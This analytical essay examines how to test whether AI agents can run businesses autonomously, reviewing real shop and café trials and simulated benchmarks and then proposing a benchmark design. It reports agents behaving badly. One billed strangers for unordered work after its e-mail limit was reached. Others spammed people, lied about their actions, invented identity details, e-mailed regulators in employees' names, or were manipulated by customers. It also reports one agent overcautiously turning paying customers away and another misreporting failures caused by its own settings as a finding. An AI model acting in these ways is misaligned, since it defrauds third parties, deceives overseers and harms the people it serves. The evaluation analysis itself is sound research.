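The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to find customers. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They were also supposed to manage without human help.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
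| Smallest loss | $18 | $95 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $254 | $503 | $311 |
| Sales, all five businesses | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue, all five businesses | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Spending, all five businesses | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |

The spending figures are revenue plus losses, and they leave out the cost of running the models.

A business that made no decisions and spent nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15 that the models ran. Students, by contrast, passed the random-strategy criterion by beating random decisions.

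Andon Labs remarked that GPT-6.2 Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but Astra was not entirely idle. It spent $65 per business on advertising without making a sale, so it did worse than a company that did nothing would have. It also filed 21 requests for human help, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away.

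Claude took more risks and found more customers. Its highest-revenue business, same-day printed funeral programs, brought in $338 from two orders but lost $503, the largest loss of any business in the trial. Four builders paid a total of $316 for reports on whether their plans met energy codes. Claude's other five sales totaled $44.

With five businesses per model, the order of the first two models could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The gap between Astra and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.02), but it mostly reflects how little Astra spent. Ranked by revenue, Claude would come first and Astra last. Claude's 11 sales are probably the trial's most informative result about economic autonomy, because they are the only sign that an agent could find paying customers more than once.

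All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for human-run businesses at about 4%. Eleven sales at 1.7% means roughly 650 clicks. If 4% of those clicks had led to purchases of the same average value, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640, which is $70 less than it spent, excluding the cost of the model. That assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfill. So Claude's main weakness was persuading people who had already reached its websites to buy.

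### What three days can show

A 77-hour trial is long enough to show whether an agent can set up a business, open it to the public and make a first sale. It also shows how an agent treats rules that get in its way.

A 77-hour trial can't show whether customers come back, or whether the agent learns which of its advertisements work. It includes all the setup costs but excludes most of the sales they might lead to. The best AI run in CEO-Bench also lost money at first, so it would have looked like a failure in a 77-hour trial. Results also depend on the season. One of Claude's businesses, Santa Picked Up, would presumably have sold less in February.

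According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that the leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The first claim is a fair reading of this trial if "profitable" means profitable within days, though most people would probably not make a new online business profitable in three days either. A single round can't show that models are getting close, because that requires a comparison with earlier or later models in the same trial.

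### Seven models and $12,431 in invoices

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a similar trial without the rule against contacting strangers. Seven models each got $300, a bank account, a payment system, an e-mail address and an unlocked Mac mini for 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with autonomous businesses, designed, ran and reported the trial itself, but it published the agents' full records for others to check.

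No agent earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together, the seven agents spent about $360 of their $2,100 and sent 2,797 e-mails. Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's public code for faults. When its e-mail provider blocked it from sending more messages, it sent invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver those for it. It billed strangers $12,350 in 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent invoices for another $81 after reaching its own e-mail limit. It had collected hundreds of addresses from a job seekers' forum, and one job seeker complained of getting its advertisements about three times a day.

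The staff stopped both runs and voided every invoice. Nobody knows how many recipients would otherwise have paid, so the zero is partly a result of human intervention. Qwen's reasoning records contain a question about whether the invoices were too aggressive, followed by the conclusion that they were "a legitimate sales action". In a real company, acting on that conclusion could have led to a fraud complaint.

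Most of the agents did little for much of the time. One, Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. The seven agents' advertisements appeared only 76 times, and their websites drew 11 genuine visitors. With so few visitors, the lack of sales is almost no evidence of whether anyone would have wanted the products. But the agents were bad at finding customers, since they had money left to advertise with. Each model ran only once, so the trial can't rank them.

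Bottleneck Labs also published the cost of running its models, which MMM-Bench leaves out. Running the seven models cost about $2,800 ($400 per agent), nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses. At the same cost per agent, the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench would have lost $6,000 more than the $2,742 in the published results. This is only a rough estimate because the models and their prices differ.

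### Project Vend

The trial with the best results has run for much longer. After publishing the first Vending-Bench, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic to have an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and set the prices, and customers messaged it on Slack.

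The business was only partly real. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's e-mails reached no one outside the experiment. Andon Labs employees also restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, a drink that costs $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 would sell for about $1.88. After a customer pointed out the problem, the agent announced it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

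Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, reports much better results. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over the business, which expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic and Andon Labs also changed many other things. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering, and check prices in a browser. It also had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The customers also became easier to deal with, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

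Anthropic may have made things worse by adding a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes spent whole nights congratulating each other. Since they ran on the same model, the chief executive had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

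People still did a lot of the work. They approved the agent's purchases, delivered the goods, filled the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the company's seven real vending machines. Agents made all the business decisions but could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and physical tasks.

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the office business was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may be right, but he has an interest in the answer, and confirming it would require a person to run the same shop under the same conditions. The business also had unusual advantages. It sold to office workers a few steps away, many of whom were curious about it, and it did not pay rent as an ordinary shop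 does.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs tried harder conditions in April 2026, when it opened two businesses that depended on the public.

Andon Market is a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent called Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* gives the opening date as April 10 and the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

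In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reporter who visited a week after the opening found many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms, an empty front window and no price tags. Early revenue was only about $2,000. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, said that Luna could do each necessary task by itself but might be missing something more strategic. Vending-Bench was meant to detect this kind of weakness.

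Luna's prediction was wrong. In September, five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized another reporter's visit under a headline about the store's lack of customers and fast losses. One visit can't show how busy a shop usually is, but Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses that month, along with satisfied employees.

A Google Gemini agent called Mona took over a lease for a café in Stockholm, arranged electricity, internet and permits, and hired two baristas. By May 12, about four weeks after opening, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which cites an Associated Press story.

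Two accounts from the same week give opposite impressions of these results. Landymore's headline describes Mona driving the café out of business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) focuses on revenue, which was 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in the first 14 days.

Neither figure shows how well Mona was managing. Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, but PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit. If Mona paid it from the same budget, the deposit accounts for most of the money spent. The early revenue may also be unrepresentative. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the 14-day total includes both deals, they made up 27% of it, and some of that money was for coffee Mona still had to supply. A café famous for its AI manager can probably attract such deals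 more easily than an ordinary one, at least for a while.

### Do simulation scores predict real results?

The ideal evidence would come from a group of models that had all run the same simulated business and the same real one. The table shows the closest matches available. The Vending-Bench 2 scores are average final balances.

| Model in the real trial | Real result | Closest simulated score |
|---|---|---|
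| GPT-6.2 Astra | Average loss of $89 in MMM-Bench | $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Average loss of $203 in MMM-Bench | $9,628 for the same model |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Average loss of $256 in MMM-Bench | $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No revenue in Bottleneck Labs' trial | $9,619 for the same model |
| Grok 4.5 | No outside revenue in Bottleneck Labs' trial | $9,047 for Grok 4.6 |
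| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money in Project Vend | $2,218 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original Vending-Bench |

Only two of the six rows compare the same model's results in the simulation and the real trials. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol were $9 apart in the simulation. In the real trials, one made 11 sales and the other made none, but Claude had more than three times as much money per business and advertised far more.

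The three MMM-Bench models at least ran under the same conditions. If the related versions stand in for the missing ones, the simulated order is Gemini, GPT, Claude, while the real order by profit is GPT, Claude, Gemini. The rank correlation is −0.5 whether the real order is based on profit or revenue. Neither result means much, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six.

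Using related versions is a weak substitute in any case, since Claude Fable 5.2 earned far more in Vending-Bench 2 than Fable 5.1 did.

The businesses also required different work. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with a machine, a location and a type of product people buy. In MMM-Bench, it has to invent the product and find the customers. Different tools would affect the results even if the businesses were the same, since CEO-Bench's models did worse in other software. Human help makes the results from real businesses even harder to interpret. Project Vend's profits partly reflect the judgment of people who approved purchases and canceled bad contracts, whereas Bottleneck Labs' staff stepped in only to stop the damage.

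Finally, all the short trials ended in losses. When no business makes a profit, ranking agents by profit mostly ranks them by how little they spent. Even a simulation score that perfectly measured business skill might then be uncorrelated with the trial results, or negatively correlated, because skilled agents may be more willing to invest.

The trend over time gives slightly better evidence. Slides that AI Engineer (2026) published from an Andon Labs talk show record balances for Western models in Vending-Bench 2 rising by about $799 a month from 2025 to 2026. Over roughly the same period, Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks. The two should improve together if the simulation measures something useful. But Project Vend is a single business that also got better tools and more patient customers, and AI models improved at almost everything in those months.

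Digital clones, which copy a real business into a simulator, could eventually allow a cleaner comparison by keeping the shop and the agent's tools the same.

### High scores and ordinary office work

Epoch AI ran a comparable test of office work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and its researchers wanted to know whether models with high scores could do the researchers' jobs. They gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model had about the same information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help.

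In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to replacing an employee. The missing 35% may contain the hardest parts, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent running a shop could make a similar mistake if it ran a bad advertisement and concluded that nobody wants the product.

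In November, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Neither Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, nor any other model tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

The index could still be useful for predicting work, since it could rank the models correctly even if the best of them is not yet good enough to hire. The October leaders were also at or near the top of the index, although GPT-6 Astra's three-point lead over Fable 5.1 there (169 against 166) did not carry over to the tasks. But an index score doesn't show how good a model must be for a particular job. Finding that out requires having a model do the job. For example, Epoch found that Fable 5.1 could already make basic charts well enough, so it dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

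The same distinction applies to simulated businesses. A model that earns $15,000 in Vending-Bench 2 may well be better at business than one that earns $5,000, but we can't tell from either score whether the model can cover its costs in a real market. So far, the two models at the top of Epoch's index have not covered their costs in MMM-Bench.

### Failures that simulations had already shown

Some of the problems in the real businesses were foreseeable from the first Vending-Bench, where models forgot their orders and tried to stock goods that had not arrived.

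Mona, the café agent, placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's working memory. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries, one of which required a barista to come in at 5 a.m. on a day off.

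Agents in simulations also invented facts and acted on them, like the Claude model that tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI. In the Project Vend field trial, the agent similarly told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It later claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security team when employees questioned this.

Dishonesty also appeared in both settings. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna made false statements about its own actions in the shop. In MMM-Bench, Gemini promised customers things it did not yet have. Simulations gave useful warning of these problems, since Vending-Bench had shown agents forgetting things and inventing facts more than a year before the shop and café opened. They were less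 useful for predicting how often such failures would happen or how much they would cost.

### Failures that only real businesses exposed

**Manipulation by customers.** Anthropic's employees spent months looking for weaknesses in the agent running their shop, whereas the simulated customers in Vending-Bench 2 do little more than demand refunds. One employee persuaded the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive. The agent eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job of chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, and both agents were in favour until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

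When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try its AI shopkeeper, they persuaded it to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too generous, because they treat customers more like friends. Good pricing doesn't help an agent that can be talked into giving everything away, so a high score with simulated customers is little assurance against this kind of failure.

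**Permits and identity.** Real businesses must complete forms designed for human owners. In MMM-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini made up birth dates twice and completed tasks that the other two passed to a person. In Stockholm, Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees.

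An agent can therefore look more autonomous because it is less honest. Safety evaluators need to know that such an agent can get past forms that stop more honest ones.

**Staff.** Vending-Bench does not include managing employees. Luna made mistakes in the work schedule, monitored its employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August 2026 it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Agents had shown the same memory problem in simulations, but here it affected a person's job. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that agents find it difficult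 to act unless something prompts them. This is a serious limitation in a manager, who has to notice problems, such as lateness, that employees are unlikely to report.

**Physical surroundings.** Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A simulator usually describes the agent's surroundings in text and leaves out whatever its designer considers irrelevant. An agent running a real business has to find out for itself what the kitchen contains, or ask.

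The most important difference for economic autonomy is that an agent running a real business has to find demand. Simulators such as Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench start with customers who want something the agent can sell, and the agent's task is to serve them profitably.

Project Vend, the one real business with mostly profitable weeks, had customers from the start. They worked in the same building and told the agent what they wanted. The agent running Andon Market had to guess what passers-by would buy, and it stocked a lot of candles. Ten of the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench never made a sale.

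The designer of a simulation could include product ideas that nobody wants, but would first have to decide which ideas those are. An agent could then do well by learning the designer's opinions about the market. Claude could only discover whether real people will pay for same-day funeral programs by advertising them.

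## Designing a test of economic autonomy

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent could run an online shop selling lamps and other household goods without human help. The agent starts with $10,000, a catalog of 200 products, e-mail, a bank account and an advertising account. For about one simulated year, it finds suppliers, sets prices, answers customers and pays its bills. Each design choice in this hypothetical test addresses a problem that student games or AI benchmarks have already had.

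### Three claims and three pass marks

The evaluator should start by writing down what a high score would prove. Many benchmark designers skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, examined whether language model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or didn't define it, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

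Economic autonomy is too broad to test directly. It covers at least three claims, each of which needs its own score.

| Claim | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has commercial skill | Final value of the shop, leaving out the cost of the AI model | A higher average than a simple pricing rule earns in the same markets |
| The agent can sustain itself | Money left after paying for everything, including the model | More than the starting $10,000 in at least one run in ten |
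| The agent is ready to run a shop for an owner | Profit in the worst runs, conduct, and how often people had to step in | A profit in 95% of runs, no serious misconduct, and a successful field trial |

The second pass mark is low because an agent that usually fails can still be dangerous. Outside its operators' control, it might be able to copy itself. If only 30 of 100 copies stay in business, but each survivor earns enough to pay for four copies, the 100 copies become 120. A 30% success rate would therefore concern a safety evaluator, even though it would be too low for a shop owner choosing a manager.

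An agent can pass the first test and fail the second because of what it costs to run. A dashboard from Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, shows that by June 22, 2026, the company's San Francisco shop had taken in $17,194 and used $15,744 worth of AI model usage. That left $1,450 for stock, rent and wages. Simulations usually ignore this bill. Fan and colleagues point out that E-Commerce Bench doesn't charge agents for using tools, which leaves the cost to whoever deploys the agent.

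The test shop therefore deducts the real cost of running the model from the agent's account each week. Model prices change quickly and could make the result outdated within months, so the evaluator should also publish how many tokens each run used. Anyone can then recalculate the profit at new prices. The new figure will only be approximate, because an agent with cheaper tokens might have chosen to think for longer.

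Developers already use business simulations to support claims about both a model's skill and its conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the report published with the model, includes its Vending-Bench results, which measure skill. According to the summary page *Andon Labs*, that company has also tested the conduct of Claude models for Anthropic's system cards since at least Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview, it threatened in the instructions to shut down agents that earned too little. This is a sensible way to find out what a model will do under pressure, but it is less useful for predicting how the model would treat the customers of an ordinary shop. Neither the skill results nor the conduct results show whether the model could pay for itself.

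### How testing agents differs from testing students

Several lessons from student games apply unchanged to AI agents. Luck greatly affects the result of a single game, a simple strategy can beat careful reasoning, and skill at one game may not transfer to another.

Agents are easier to test than students in some ways, because evaluators can control what they remember. An agent can repeat a simulation with no memory of the first run. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. Evaluators can save the market, the agent's files and its working memory at any moment, then resume from there with another model or a different decision. A teacher can't do the same with students, because they can't be given identical memories of running a company.

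Two agents that start identically can soon face different customers if one random number generator produces every chance event, because an agent that orders an extra market report could change all the later draws. CEO-Bench (Chen et al.) avoids this by giving each part of the simulator its own generator. An agent that pays for market research then discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere. The test shop uses the same method.

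Other differences make agents harder to judge. Unlike the graduates a company hires, copies of an agent all share the same weaknesses, so a swindler who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to all of them. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a test result may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The biggest difference is that developers can train a model for the test.

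### Training on the test

A developer can put a model through thousands of simulated years before an evaluator sees it. This is a problem only if the practice doesn't transfer beyond the simulator. A model that has learned how to estimate demand deserves its high score, but the score is misleading if the model has only learned the best price for each lamp in a particular simulator.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how easily test material gets into training. It originally stated that Anthropic had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. In a correction, Anthropic said it had also included puzzles from the public test set. The reported scores were still informative because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

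The evaluator should do the same with markets. Anyone can practice in the public ones, while an independent organization keeps the others hidden. The hidden markets differ in how customers respond to prices, seasons and advertising, not only in the names of products and suppliers. Names still matter, and Fan and colleagues invented them for their sales promotions so that models could not recognize China's largest shopping festival and set prices from memory.

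Comparing scores in the public and hidden markets shows how much of a score comes from practice. Suppose a model earns $9,000 in the public markets and $4,000 in the hidden ones, while a simple rule earns $3,000 in both. The model's advantage over the rule falls from $6,000 to $1,000, so most of that advantage was specific to the markets the model had practiced in.

Outsiders cannot check a secret test, and the test does not stay secret for long. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so the company being tested receives every message in the test. The independent organization should therefore use each hidden market for only one round of testing and then publish it. If the organization also publishes a digital fingerprint of the market's files before the round, anyone can later confirm that the files are the same.

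An agent may do well in a hidden market by using general knowledge about shops rather than learning from its customers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found a similar problem on 18 scientific data-analysis tasks, where Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. To check for this, the evaluator can run the shop a few more times but give the agent sales reports from an unrelated shop. If the agent earns nearly as much, its score is weak evidence that it can learn from a market.

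*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric with similar requirements for studies of AI agents. To get the best rating for construct validity, a study must define precisely what it measures and address other explanations for its results, such as memorization or instruction-following.

Another explanation is that the shop measures general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. One of them, BBQ, is supposed to measure bias, but its accuracy ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. The comparison with a long non-business task, described earlier, would show whether the shop has the same problem.

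### Settings that flatter the model

A developer can also raise a score by choosing the model's reasoning effort and the software that connects it to its tools. A lower effort setting sometimes scores better than the maximum. In E-Commerce Bench, GLM 5.2 averaged ¥301,000 at its "high" setting and ¥115,000 at "max", a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.03). Andon Labs likewise found that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Vending-Bench at "High" than at "Max". Anthropic's report on Fable 5 originally gave "max" as the model's best setting for Vending-Bench, and Anthropic later corrected this to "high".

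Reporting the best of several settings inflates a score even if the settings make no difference. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000, and a developer tries five equally good settings with five runs each. Each setting's average has a standard error of about $900 (2,000/√5). Chance alone will typically put the best of the five averages about $1,000 above the true average.

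The developer should therefore choose the settings in the public markets and commit to them before the hidden round. Every model also runs once through the hidden markets with the same standard software, because a shop owner may not have access to the developer's tools. Standard software may hold some models back, which is a good reason to publish both results. Only the stronger result counts for the claim about self-sufficiency, since someone trying to make an agent support itself would also look for the best tools.

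That person could also train the agent specifically for the task. Anthropic did not train a model to be a shopkeeper for the second phase of Project Vend, so the results don't show how well a specialist would do. Safety evaluators should test at least one model that has practiced extensively in the public markets.

### Ending the game

If the agent knows the last day, it can use end-play. One remedy is to count everything the company owns at the end. Business Arena calculates the final score as

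cash + 0.97 × money owed to the company + 0.85 × stock − debts

The lamp company finished with $230,000 in cash after a normal final quarter, or $360,000 if it stopped research and production. After a normal quarter, it also holds 10,000 lamps that cost $100,000 to make. This formula values them at $85,000, so the company scores $315,000. That reduces the advantage of end-play from $130,000 to $45,000. The remaining gap is the $30,000 saved on research plus the $15,000 difference between the lamps' cost and their value under the formula.

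The test shop values stock at its purchase cost or its current market price, whichever is lower. Using purchase cost alone would reward the coffee roasters that sold each other coffee for $12,000 a kilogram, because each kilogram would add $10,200 to the score.

The other remedy is to make the end unpredictable. After each period, the game continues with probability *p*. The expected number of later periods is

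*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

A move that gains *g* now and costs *c* in each later period pays, on average, only when *g* is greater than *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, the gain must be more than 19 times the cost per period. The lamp company saved $30,000 by skipping research but lost $10,000 in profit every quarter afterward. Skipping research is worthwhile in a quarter known to be the last, but with *p* = 0.95 the expected loss is $190,000.

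Random stopping also has a weakness, because it makes distant costs look smaller. Suppose the agent can get $1,000 now by promising to pay $1,500 in ten weeks. If the game continues each week with probability 0.95, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting until the payment is due (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The expected cost is about $900, so the bad loan looks profitable.

The test shop uses both remedies. The game has a 5% chance of ending after week 33 and after each later week, so it lasts 52 weeks on average. The agent knows this rule. The final score subtracts all debts in full, including those not yet due, so taking the bad loan no longer raises the score.

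Games of different lengths add noise, since a shop that stays open longer has more time to earn. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator draws the end dates in advance and uses the same ones for every model. About one game in 40 will last more than two years, which is expensive, but setting a maximum length would create a known final day again.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how much results vary and on the smallest difference that matters. For two models whose results have the same standard deviation σ, the number of runs each model needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level is about

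*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With an illustrative σ of $2,000 and a δ of $1,000, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63.

| Difference to detect | Runs per model | Cost at $104 a run | Cost at $810 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 4 | $416 | $3,240 |
| $2,000 | 16 | $1,664 | $12,960 |
| $1,000 | 63 | $6,552 | $51,030 |
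| $500 | about 250 | $26,000 | $202,500 |

The costs per run are those of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs calculates them without providers' discounts for repeated input, so the real bills may be lower. Halving the difference that the test can detect quadruples its cost. An evaluator who only wants to screen out weak models can stop after a few runs, while one helping a company choose between two leading models may need all 63.

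Business Arena shows why even ten runs may be too few. Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each, and the ten-run averages had a reliability of 0.944, compared with 0.626 for single runs. These figures are high mainly because the models differed so widely, with averages from $20,856 to $188,488. The top two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, were $19,621 apart, but their standard deviations were $66,641 and $47,185. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 136 runs of each model.

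Starting both models in the same markets under the same conditions can reduce the number of markets needed. If the two models' results in the same market have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 markets are enough to detect a $1,000 difference. The correlation might be much weaker, since two shops that start out the same can soon diverge widely. The evaluator should measure the correlation in the public markets before relying on it.

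All 150 runs in Business Arena took place in the same simulated world, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show how the models would do in another. Performance could vary widely between worlds. In *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a small Indian general store over three different months, one model, Gemma 4, made 37,226 rupees in its best month and lost 40,762 in its worst. Each model played each month only once, so some of that range may be luck.

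The test shop therefore uses 63 hidden markets, and each model plays once in each. Running a model 63 times in one market would measure its performance precisely, but only for that market. The evaluator then repeats the test in ten of the markets to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from luck. With these repeats, testing a model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra would cost about $59,000.

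Averages can hide failures. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, although it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but lost money in one of its ten runs, while four lower-ranked models made a profit in every run. Ten good runs are weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails 26% of the time has a 5% chance of producing them. To have the same chance of producing 63 good runs, a model would have to fail less than 5% of the time.

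For each model, the evaluator should publish the average result, the share of runs that lost money, and the average of the worst six runs. The average of six is more useful than the single worst run, which may just reflect a very difficult market. A safety evaluator should also look at the best runs, since a few successful copies of the model could be enough to cause harm.

### Baselines

The test should run at least three null strategies as baselines in the same markets. One does nothing, one makes random decisions within a sensible range, and one follows a plain rule for prices and orders. Churiwal and colleagues ran their baselines before testing any AI model. An unmanaged store lost 114,995 rupees in 30 days, mostly because it still had to pay wages and rent, while a scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434. The best of the four models averaged 13,683, and two models lost more than the unmanaged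 store.

These figures also show how much the choice of baseline affects a percentage. The best model made 13% as much profit as the scripted shopkeeper. Measured from the unmanaged store's loss, however, it got 59% of the way to the shopkeeper's result:

(13,683 + 114,995) / (103,434 + 114,995) = 0.59

Both percentages are correct, so the evaluator should publish the results of every baseline in dollars and let readers make their own comparisons.

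An expert baseline shows how much better an agent could do. It should have only the information that agents have. KiranaBench's scripted shopkeeper could see its stock directly, while the AI managers had to rely on what other agents told them. Pan and colleagues limited their expert strategies to visible information, and the best one made $436,195, more than twice the top model's average. Some of that lead may be luck, because they compared a collection of strategies and reported the best. To reduce this risk, the evaluator of the test shop chooses an expert strategy based on its results in the public markets, then runs it in the hidden ones.

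A scripted expert cannot show how well people would do. Few experienced online sellers would spend weeks on a simulated year, but sellers and agents could each take over the same saved shop for four simulated weeks. The sellers should get a share of the profits and time to practice with the tools. Otherwise, a poor result might only mean that they were bored or confused.

The evaluator should also try shortcuts. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues changed only the pricing in a competent strategy. Careful pricing made $144,069, a fixed high markup made $93,806, and selling close to cost made $35,697. The shortcuts lost, as they should, but the fixed markup still made more than eight of the 15 AI models averaged, although the markets were different. An evaluator who checked only that the best strategy wins would miss this.

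### Scoring conduct separately

An agent can complete a task while breaking the rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent handled the task, whether it followed policy, and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. A single success score can combine these very different results.

Business Arena fines agents that sell without a permit, so misconduct lowers their profit. The fine for the *k*th illegal sale is 15% of the order's value or $500, whichever is more, multiplied by *k* up to a maximum of five. Ten small violations cost $20,000, a quarter of the starting capital. This discourages careless agents, but deliberate violations can still be profitable. On large orders, the first three fines are 15%, 30% and 45% of the order's value. An agent with a profit margin of 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average, could pay each of them and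 still make money on the sale. Raising the fines would stop this, but the size of the fine would then determine how much honesty affects the ranking.

The test charges the agent's shop the fines that a real shop would face and reports the agent's conduct separately. Every run includes a customer who is owed a refund, a competitor who suggests fixing prices, a product that requires a permit, and a supplier who asks what other suppliers charge. The suppliers' prices follow fixed rules, so the agent can't lower them by lying, but an attempt still shows that it is willing to lie for a better price.

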